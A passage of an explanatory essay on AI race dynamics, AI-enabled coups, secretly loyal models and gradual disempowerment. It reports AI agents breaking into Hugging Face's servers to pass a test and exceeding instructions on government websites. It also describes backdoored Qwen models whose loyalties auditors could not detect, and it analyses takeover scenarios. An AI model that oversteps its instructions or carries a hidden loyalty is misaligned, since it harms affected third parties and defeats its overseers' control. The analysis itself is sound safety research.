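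These thresholds are high. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade works out to a little over 1% a year. At a risk of 1% a year, companies that thought only about profit would pace together only if doing so slowed their growth by less than about one percentage point. The relevant risk could be higher, because a disaster in the model is any event that permanently ends both companies' profits, which includes more than extinction. Fudenberg and Koh also note that companies would pace more readily if they cared about harm to other people.

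Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because companies have less growth to give up. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that can hide a new model until release can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, companies discount future profits by 30% a year, and growth follows the figures above. If the risk of disaster is 11% a year, pacing can last only if companies can hide new models for no more than about four months. If the risk is 15%, that limit rises to about 22 months.

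So information about rivals helps here, although it usually did harm in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model each team chooses its level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives it a reason to take more risk. Companies that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same information to check that a rival is holding back, and can respond if it is not. Repeated adjustment seems closer to how AI companies compete, since they release new models every few months. But the older result may still apply when a company thinks the next model will decide the race and nobody will have time to respond.

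### People and language models in a race game

The race game that people and language models played in 2026 comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). A company that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. Suppose there is one big prize within reach. If the risk of a setback is below 33%, companies do better on average when they all skip precautions, because the extra speed outweighs the losses. If the risk is above 78%, companies that copy their more successful rivals end up careful. Between those figures, they would all do better if they were all careful, but reckless companies beat careful ones and others copy the winners.

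Han and colleagues conclude that rules enforcing safety would help only in the middle range, and could do harm when the risk is low. That conclusion depends on who bears the risk. A company may reasonably accept a 30% chance of losing its own money, but that does not make it acceptable to impose a 30% chance of catastrophe on everyone else. Han and colleagues find similar results when the companies in the race share the setback, but this still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

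In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play this race online in pairs, each running a company. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

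Only the winner then faced a possible setback, which would wipe out all their earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum would face a 30% chance of losing everything.

On average, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The results supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han made before the experiment: that people would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and that people who liked gambling would be less careful.

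They then looked for other patterns among 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113).

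The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful than they would be alone, because every participant had a rival. It is better evidence that recklessness spreads once a race has started. A company that sees its competitor skip a test may be more likely to skip one too, although managers with lawyers, regulators and months to decide might not behave like strangers playing a short game.

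In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 73% for Gemini 3 Flash and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

These differences may not reflect how much the models prioritise safety. When the researchers described a company's executive as a risk-taker rather than cautious, Unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. Pham and colleagues also tested how well an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A model can therefore give sensible-looking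 answers while losing track of who is ahead.

They also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The model by Armstrong and colleagues would lead us to expect more unsafe choices with more players, but neither system showed a steady increase. However, adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompts, so this is not a clean test of that prediction.

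### What companies have done

In a well-documented case, competitive pressure led Uber to switch off a car's emergency brake, though the car was far simpler than the systems in these models.

The causes are less clear in OpenAI's case. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, the company monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every test and training run in which its models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, does not say whether speed or cost influenced this choice. It does say that the expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This extra computing is an alignment tax, and a company in a close race would have an obvious reason to avoid it.

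OpenAI did pay it, and also stopped some of its work. Immediately after the break-in, it halted some research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. When it announced the pause in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller tests. The main reasons OpenAI gave were the break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

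In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. Condon reports that it did so hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that agents searching US government websites that summer had exceeded their instructions. In one case agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

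Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not stop in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI therefore slowed down without waiting for Anthropic to do the same, which is hard to explain if competition always forces companies to cut safety.

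In the newer models, a leader may pause alone if it thinks the risk is high enough, and OpenAI had just had good reason to raise its estimate. But it also had more ordinary reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into another company's servers, and a repeat could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. OpenAI would have borne part of that harm, whereas most of the people harmed by a global catastrophe would have no connection to the company.

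The first pause was also short, and both followed incidents. They show that a leading company will give up some weeks of progress after a scare, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would give up a year, or its leading position, because of a danger that had not yet appeared. By December OpenAI was asking for shared rules, arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

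### What the models leave out

The models by Armstrong, Roussel, Fudenberg and their colleagues assume complete safety is possible for a developer willing to go slowly enough. In the models by Armstrong, Roussel and their colleagues, a developer without rivals would be completely safe, so all the risk comes from the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company without rivals might still run ahead of safety research, because its profits grow with its capability and a disaster costs it only its own future profits. With the invented growth figures used earlier, it would do so at any risk below 25% a year. None of these models includes the risk that a developer goes slowly and still fails to solve alignment. That risk could be part of the 8 points that did not depend on racing in the earlier example of the diplomat and the engineer. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence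 at any speed could accept all these results and still expect a developer with no rivals and plenty of time to fail.

The models also assume that everyone agrees about the risk. In practice, companies can look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have done in August. If several companies could build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger will probably be the first to go ahead. This could happen even if none of them felt any pressure from the others.

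The models treat safety as something that only slows a company down. Their most important omission is that safety can also make a product more competitive, and leaving this out probably makes them too pessimistic. A company whose coding assistant deletes a customer's files will lose that customer. Training the assistant to follow instructions more carefully makes it safer and also more useful to customers.

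A small change to the first example shows how much this could matter. Suppose customers insist on reliability, so that the first 0.6 of safety doesn't slow a team down and only further precautions do. The leader still has a lead of 0.2 and can use all of it for extra safety, because a rival could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution that slows its own progress. The leader's safety would be 0.8 instead of 0.25, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 20%.

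But customers pay only for safety they can see. They will notice an assistant that deletes files, but not the kind of system Carlsmith worries about, which behaves well until it has a chance to gain power. Customers also have little influence over what happens before a product reaches them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal test that involved no customers.

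## Danger from people who control obedient AI

In mathematical models of an AI race, the best outcome is a safe victory, in which somebody wins and the winner's AI works as intended. Whether this is good for everyone else depends on what the winner intends. A few people with capable, obedient AI might use it to take power over everyone else, and they might not need anyone else's agreement.

Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

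*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. The report considers systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup with such systems, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

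### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs and obeyed only one person, their refusal would matter much less.

Suppose a president loses an election and wants to stay in office. He needs twenty senior officers and officials to cooperate, and each has a 10% chance of refusing and alerting the public. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them refuses is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI does the work of eighteen of them, he needs only two people, and the chance rises to 81%. These numbers are invented, and officers watch one another, so they tend to refuse together. But the fewer people he has to ask, the less likely it is that someone refuses.

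Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how AI could help such a president at each stage. It could watch his opponents, censor them, produce propaganda and look for weaknesses in the constitution. Drones and robots could do the work of soldiers, and AI could do the jobs of people who went on strike. Eventually he could even replace his own supporters, whom dictators normally have to keep happy, so his rule might be unusually hard to end.

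Someone trying to seize power with obedient military robots might need only a few battalions of them, rather than enough to replace the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that some coups have succeeded with forces that small because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

The president in the power grid example was already in this position on a small scale. He could black out the opposition's cities because no engineer had to agree to it. People in those cities suffer because he no longer needs anyone's consent, including theirs. This differs from the case where people willingly hand their decisions to AI.

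A small group can end up with this kind of power without a coup. One commenter on the report worried about everyone outside the country that controls the most powerful AI. Even if that country stayed a democracy, foreigners would have no vote in it, and its government might no longer need their trade or goodwill.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

An army of robots that openly obeyed the president would alarm people, who might stop him before the army was ready. A plotter would be more likely to succeed with AI that seemed to serve the public. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model.

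Secret loyalties can be narrow or broad. A narrow one might make a model do one fixed thing when it sees a certain password. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its hidden master in everything it did, and would use its own judgement about how to do so.

Researchers have already built AI models with narrow secret loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained versions of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to favour a particular actor under specific conditions. Auditors who could question the models but not look inside them failed to distinguish them from normal models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. Nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce a broad loyalty, which a coup would probably need.

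The closest public case to a secret loyalty involves Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about who made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody put it there on purpose. But it shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without disclosure to users.

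Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are most worried about the leaders of AI companies. If a company's AI systems did most of its research and obeyed the chief executive, he could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would help build the one after it and could pass on its loyalty. Eventually the company might sell secretly loyal systems to the army, which would have no reason to suspect them.

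This would work only if the chief executive solved a large part of the alignment problem. His systems would have to keep the same hidden aim through several generations and never act on it too early. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists three conditions that must all hold for catastrophic harm, including that the plotter can train the AI to be loyal. Anyone who thinks nobody knows how to give an AI lasting aims should therefore worry less about secret loyalties and more about misalignment.

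Secret loyalties may also be easier to find than misaligned aims, because they have to favour somebody. With a misaligned system, an auditor might not know what aim to look for. To find a secret loyalty, the auditor could give a model the same task many times, changing only who would benefit, and check whether it treats the company's chief executive differently from a stranger. This test could still miss a loyalty that appears only in response to a password, or one in a model that recognises the test.

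### One person with the best AI

The people who run a leading AI project could also keep its best systems to themselves. Few organisations can afford to build the most capable AI, and each has only a few leaders. These leaders could say a new model is too dangerous to share, which might be true, and then use it privately.

This would give them help that no previous plotter has had. In Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's account, a leading project could run millions of superintelligent systems at once. These systems could design new weapons without human engineers, who might tell a journalist. They could also hack into the army's existing robots and drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that hacking weapons has an advantage over bombing them, because the attacker can then use the weapons as well as deny them to the defender.

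Exclusive access to superior AI makes the other routes to power easier too. A president could ask the AI which military systems would support him in a coup. A chief executive could use it to hide loyalties so well that nobody with weaker AI could find them.

The report's summary ends with a story that combines these points. In 2030 the US government merges its leading AI work into one project under a scientist called Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his work, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The army tests those systems, finds nothing wrong and puts them into its drones and tanks. When the president moves towards a war, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

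Reeves does not set out to become a dictator. He takes each step partly because he distrusts the other people who might control the technology. Several readers of the report noticed that fear of a coup could affect real leaders in the same way and lead them to put their own allies in charge of AI companies.

### Rivals, slow adoption and the law

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain how the power would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that those ways depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, and obedient AI could replace such people. But other companies, cautious generals and courts might still obstruct someone plotting to seize power.

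Rivals would make a plot much harder to carry out. If five companies had equally capable AI, the other four could look for hidden loyalties in the fifth company's systems and help the government defend itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that the danger is greatest when one project is well ahead.

They think such a lead could appear quickly once AI can improve itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a related reason why small leads might grow. Suppose two economies follow the same path, one a year ahead of the other, and growth starts at 10% a year and doubles every year. The leader is 10% richer at first, then 20%, 40% and 80% richer, even though the other economy stays only a year behind. If growth stayed at 10%, the gap would stay at 10% too. Nobody knows whether AI will make growth accelerate like this, and a rival can also steal or copy the leader's work.

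Foreign rivals would probably do less to prevent a coup than domestic ones. James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons will keep deterring invasion. If he is right, one country or ruler is less likely to take over the whole world. But nuclear weapons would also protect a usurper who took over a country that had them, and other countries could do little to rescue its citizens.

Slow adoption is another obstacle. Armies test new weapons for years, and generals have reasons not to hand their jobs to machines. As long as most soldiers are human, a ruler still has to persuade them to obey. Even with excellent AI advisers, the Soviet plotters would have had to do this in 1991.

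Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect armies to adopt AI cautiously but think competition could make them hurry. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that advanced models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. That is still far from replacing soldiers. Officials and analysts may be easier to replace because their work does not need robots, so a ruler might be able to watch and punish opponents long before he could do without human soldiers. Slow adoption therefore seems a better defence against a sudden military coup than against a president who gradually stops obeying the constitution.

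The law can also protect people who refuse. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how well it protects an AI company that does so. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic was willing to let Claude help the United States fight wars, but not to let it spy on Americans en masse or kill without a human involved. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for anything lawful. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other military contractors.

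On 27 August Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures, and she considered Anthropic's supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Less than a month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, finding ample support for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

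Even Lin's ruling gave a refusing company only limited power. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The officers who refused in Moscow were hard to replace in the middle of a coup, but a government that relies on AI might need only a new contract, if another company accepts its terms. Anthropic's refusal would have been a stronger check if every capable supplier had insisted on the same limits.

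Courts also depend on officials' cooperation, because a judge who rules against a president has no troops to enforce the ruling. If AI systems do the officials' work, whether the ruling is carried out depends on whose orders those systems follow. Developers could train them to refuse illegal orders, but the methods that make AI reliably obedient could also make it more useful to a usurper.

These obstacles make a coup in the next year or two look unlikely. They may offer less protection in a country that has already automated its army and ministries, where the rivals, the cautious generals and the officials who enforce court orders could have lost much of their influence.

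### Davidson's comparison

A human takeover is not obviously better than an AI takeover. Davidson argued in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, that rule by a human might well be worse.

Davidson begins by comparing the average human with the average AI. Our ancestors often gained an evolutionary advantage from being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and people still gain from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can watch it far more closely than society can watch a person. He finds today's models nicer, more patient and more honest than most people, and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

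But Davidson points out that the humans and AI systems that would seize power are probably both worse than average, so we have to compare those rather than randomly chosen ones. This could reverse the ranking, because people know much less about the values of future AI than about human values. An AI's values might be excellent or terrible, while most humans at least care about friendship, pleasure and other familiar things.

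Davidson drew this as a graph without numbers. In an invented example with numbers, every human and AI has a score for goodness, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Any human or AI with a score below −1 would seize power given the chance.

| | AI systems | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Average goodness | 1 | 0 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2 | 1 |
| Share scoring below −1 | 16% | 16% |
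| Average goodness of those below −1 | −2.05 | −1.53 |

The same share of each group would seize power because the cutoff is exactly one standard deviation below the average in both. In a normal distribution, the members below that point average 1.525 standard deviations below the group's average. The average AI usurper therefore scores 1 − (2 × 1.525), or −2.05, and the average human usurper scores 0 − 1.525, or −1.53. AI is kinder on average but produces worse rulers because its scores are more spread out, which puts its worst members further below its average.

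### Why Davidson still leans towards AI

Davidson then says the cutoff is not quite the right way to think about this, because whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect the law, other people's freedom and the need to cooperate. An AI that cares deeply about ending poverty might seize power because it thinks that would let it end poverty faster. Its takeover would show that its developers had failed to make it accept human control, but would be weaker evidence about its other values.

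We can add this to the example by giving everyone a second score, for how reluctant they are to seize power. Suppose the least reluctant 16% of each group seize it, and let *r* be the correlation between reluctance and goodness. The average usurper's goodness is 1 − 3.05*r* for AI and −1.53*r* for humans. If *r* is 1, we get the same result as before. If *r* is 0, willingness to seize power is uncorrelated with goodness, and the average AI usurper is better by one point. The average AI usurper is better than the average human one whenever *r* is below about 0.66.

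The correlation may also be stronger for humans. Davidson expects a human usurper to be self-obsessed, with the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. If *r* is 0.4 for AI and 0.8 for humans, the average AI usurper scores −0.22 and the average human usurper −1.22.

Human values may also vary more than the example assumes. If their spread is 2 instead of 1, and everyone below −1 seizes power as in the original version, the average human usurper scores −2.28, which is worse than the AI. Some humans enjoy other people's pain or want revenge, and Davidson thinks an AI with strange goals would be much less likely to cause suffering for its own sake.

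Davidson's further reason is competence. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely intelligent, while a human ruler might make stupid and very damaging mistakes, for example when trading threats with a rival. Davidson calls this a very big deal, but he admits that a human who took an AI's advice could do just as well. The human usurper in his scenario already has a superb AI adviser, so the difference may be small.

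Davidson also sees some hope that human usurpers might become kinder once in power. People often behave badly to gain or keep something, and a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less reason to hurt anyone. He still leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

Davidson's weakest claim is probably the one about how kind future AI will be, and he raises the problem himself. Developers had trained models mainly to be helpful, harmless and honest, but he expected them to do far more training on automated tasks, which reward a system for getting things done. Such training might produce an urge to make progress every minute and avoid anything the task does not strictly require. He thought a system with these drives could waste much of the future if it took over.

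The agents that broke into Hugging Face eighteen months later behaved rather like this to get a pass mark. Some refused to take part, so their training had evidently given them some scruples, but the incident makes it harder to assume that AI will score higher than us on average.

### What people know about human rulers

*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew many replies when it appeared on the forum LessWrong. Commenters mostly agreed that the question deserved more thought, but one said the arguments had left them thinking human takeover would probably be better.

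Several commenters disputed Davidson's belief that AI will care about things humans can recognise. Neural networks often learn a different goal from the one their trainers had in mind. In one well-known case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify the measuring rulers in the photographs. Researchers can usually work out what happened in simple cases like this. One commenter expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, but admitted that this was an intuition without strong evidence.

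Others shared Carlsmith's doubts about safety tests, and thought the good behaviour of today's models was little evidence of what a more capable one would do in power. A defender of Davidson's view asked what it could mean for Claude to be only pretending if it behaved well in every situation anyone could test. The reply was that nobody can test in advance how Claude would behave if it ruled the world, because that would be a new situation.

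How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, an AI that takes over will probably have many of the values its developers tried to teach it. If it is very hard, the AI could have almost any goals, and the average score of 1 in the example is far too high. People who disagree about whether human or AI takeover would be worse may therefore be disagreeing about how hard alignment is.

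### Survival and recovery

Many commenters thought the strongest reason to prefer a human ruler to a misaligned AI was that he would probably keep humanity alive. Almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Most of what people want, apart from food and comfort, involves other people. Even a dictator who wants to be loved or feared needs people to love or fear him. An AI with a goal unrelated to people might have no use for them.

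One commenter replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Conquerors have usually spared people partly because they needed those people's help. A modern Hitler with perfect technology could kill more than 95% of humanity and replace them with AI companions that were funnier, more attractive and more obedient. The commenter thought this might be ethically little different from extinction.

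The first commenter disagreed because, if 5% of humanity survived under a tyrant, their descendants might one day be free, whereas extinction is permanent. Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died or his supporters turned on him. But AI could make both less likely by protecting him from assassins, perhaps extending his life, and replacing his supporters. Survival is therefore a strong reason to prefer a human ruler only if his regime has a reasonable chance of ending.

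Some people might also prefer death to life under the worst human rulers. A tyrant who wanted revenge could use AI to keep his enemies alive and in pain for a very long time. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding extreme suffering could therefore fear a human ruler more than a misaligned AI, even if they agreed that the human was more likely to keep humanity alive.

The goodness scores cannot settle whether AI or human usurpers would be worse, because an average hides the difference between killing everyone and ruling them badly. Suppose half of AI usurpers would kill everyone and half would govern well, while every human usurper would be a cruel dictator who eventually dies. Either group could have the higher average, depending on how many points we deduct for extinction. Carlsmith's fear of permanent disempowerment and Davidson's fear of sadism rest on different judgements about which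 outcome would be worst.

### When a coup hands power to the AI

A human takeover could also prevent an AI takeover. In his LessWrong post on the coup report, Davidson wrote that working to prevent coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were working on the problem. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that preventing coups could instead do harm, because a usurper would end the race that creates much of the danger from misaligned AI. On this view, if AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and human takeover a tenth of it, a coup would be an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10%.

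Another participant pointed out that a coup's chance of success depends on whether the AI is aligned, contrary to what that argument assumes. A usurper has to trust AI to seize power for him, and cannot easily ask humans to monitor it, because most humans oppose what he is doing. If the AI seizes power and then hands it over to him, it was probably well aligned, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

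Suppose the overall chance of an AI takeover is 30%, but only 5% in the futures where AI is obedient enough for a coup to succeed. A successful coup would then lose a tenth of the future's value to avoid a 5% chance of losing all of it, which is twice the expected loss it would prevent. It might not even remove that 5% risk, since the country could still be racing against others after the coup.

In the other futures, the attempt makes an AI takeover easier. The usurper gives a misaligned system control of weapons and removes the people who might have noticed something wrong. The system might leave him in office for a while because a human leader is useful in dealing with other governments. He could still believe he was in charge. One participant asked whether that would count as a human takeover or an AI one, but thought the label made no practical difference.

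## The argument that harm comes through consent to delegated decisions

The ministry in the power grid example lost control of its grid because its engineers let the AI system make the decisions, which it did better than they did. Nobody plotted to seize control, as the usurper who wrongly believes he is in charge did, and there was no malfunction or illegal order. Some writers think people could lose control of whole economies and governments in much the same way.

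Their argument has five premises:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at making most decisions.
2. Companies, states and individuals that delegate decisions to AI outcompete those that don't.
3. People therefore give AI authority one step at a time, without anyone using force.
4. In practice, they can't take this authority back.
5. Once people no longer make the decisions, the results gradually stop serving them.

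The conclusion is that people are more likely to come to harm because they agree to hand over power than because someone seizes it.

Even if all five premises are true, they support only part of this conclusion. They describe one way to lose control, but to call it the main way, we would have to compare it with war, human takeover and AI takeover, any of which might come sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this limit in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to voluntarily give AI more and more power, and doubts that humanity would survive the result for long. But he calls this the baseline only if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

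AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) makes a similar argument, but one of its premises is that AI systems will also take decisions nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation. The consent argument omits this premise, so it could hold even if every AI system were obedient.

AI Impacts also counters that people already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and it doesn't seem to have disempowered them. A driver who follows a satnav's route, for example, still chooses the destination. This is reassuring as long as people keep choosing the goals and can tell whether they have been met. It is less reassuring about a company whose managers ask an AI which products to make, then whom to promote, and eventually what the company should be trying to achieve.

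### Kaczynski, Joy and Dennett

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine, brought an early version of the argument to many readers. Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and one passage in it troubled him most. It was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were murderous and criminally insane, but reluctantly saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

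Kaczynski imagined machines that could do everything better than people. As society became more complex, people would let the machines make more of its decisions because the results were better. Eventually people would be unable to make the decisions that kept society running. They could not switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

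He also wrote that if people kept control, a tiny elite would control all the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. The passage therefore contains both the fear of delegation and the fear of people who control obedient AI.

Kaczynski expected people to "drift" into dependence on machines, rather than hand over power voluntarily or have machines seize it. That leaves it unclear whether they would be consenting to anything.

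His reason for the drift was that machines would decide better, and he did not mention competition. Joy found the argument about competition in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec's example was the placental mammals of North America, which took only a few thousand years to wipe out almost all the marsupials in South America after a land bridge joined the continents. He thought robot industries would do something similar to people in a completely free market, by competing with one another for matter, energy and space and driving up prices until people could no longer afford to live. But real markets aren't completely free, and he thought governments could tax the robots' output and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

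Joy worried more about new technologies that could copy themselves, and about individuals using them to kill on a huge scale. But he noticed that in each case the danger built up through small, sensible advances. When he took his fears about people merging with robots to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but someone worried about delegation might find it alarming, because people who get used to each change have little reason to stop.

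In Edge's *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the idea of a superintelligence taking over the world to an urban legend. He said it distracted people from the more immediate danger that they were about to give up control to machines that could not think. Each step made sense on its own. Nobody with a calculator does long sums by hand, and once a machine diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

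Dennett saw nothing wrong with delegating decisions to machines as long as people did not delude themselves about what the machines understood or let their own skills wither. He thought the first condition would be very hard to meet, because people have overestimated how much computers understand since Eliza, a simple chatbot. They would then give machines "authority far beyond their competence".

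The machines Kaczynski described deserve people's trust as decision-makers, at least at first, unlike those Dennett described. Better AI would therefore reduce the danger Dennett described and increase the one Kaczynski described. Dennett was writing about systems such as IBM's Watson, and his description of machines as clueless in almost all regards fits current models poorly. His point about excessive trust fits them better. People tend to judge a system by what they have seen it do well, and a more capable system gives them more reason to trust it with tasks they haven't seen it do.

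### Why institutions might stop serving people

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. If AI systems obey their owners, and the owners are people, it isn't obvious why the results would harm people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest answer so far. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also can't work without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it.

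Once AI does the work, that reason disappears. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, so it has less incentive to represent them. Citizens might try to vote for protection, but Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. A company that saves money by replacing its workers can spend some of it on lobbying, or on persuading the public that replacing workers is good. The resulting policies then help it replace more workers. At worst, people would be unable to get even the resources they need to stay alive.

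States that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what to expect. Many are authoritarian, and their rulers depend less on taxing ordinary people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work, which a fully automated country would not.

Mowshowitz puts less weight on taxes and more on force. Rulers have had to keep people fed because hungry people can strike, refuse to fight or rebel. This resembles the argument that obedient AI makes coups easier, though here nobody has to plan a coup. Mowshowitz points out that many dictators have treated people terribly even while depending on them. That suggests rulers might be much worse if they didn't depend on people. It also suggests that dependence never protected people very well, so losing it might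 matter somewhat less than Kulveit and colleagues think.

The economist Tyler Cowen was not convinced. Mowshowitz quotes him asking when humans were ever in control, and predicting that AI systems would check one another because those of rival countries are unlikely to collude. Mowshowitz replied that the argument does not involve collusion. People have never collectively controlled the course of history, but their separate needs and choices have shaped it, and institutions that neglected those needs too much have tended to break down.

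One defender of the argument illustrates how people could lose out without any conspiracy by imagining monkeys who own shares in the human economy. Nobody wants to harm the monkeys, but companies keep bidding for the forest and governments keep taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with shares have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

Unlike the monkeys, though, people with obedient AI could have it look after their interests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated and expects people to deal with many of the problems as they arise. It gives more weight to a version in which AI is only partly aligned. Such systems would not seek power, but they would not look after people's interests very well. An AI managing someone's savings, for example, might report healthy profits every month while missing what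 that person would have cared about most. In this version, misalignment causes part of the harm, so the argument is no longer about obedient AI.

### Whether people would really be consenting

Consent has to be informed, and the ministry's engineers probably knew what they were agreeing to at each step. One year they let the system set prices, and the next they let it decide which power stations to repair. But nobody asked whether they would agree to forget how the grid worked, and they might have refused.

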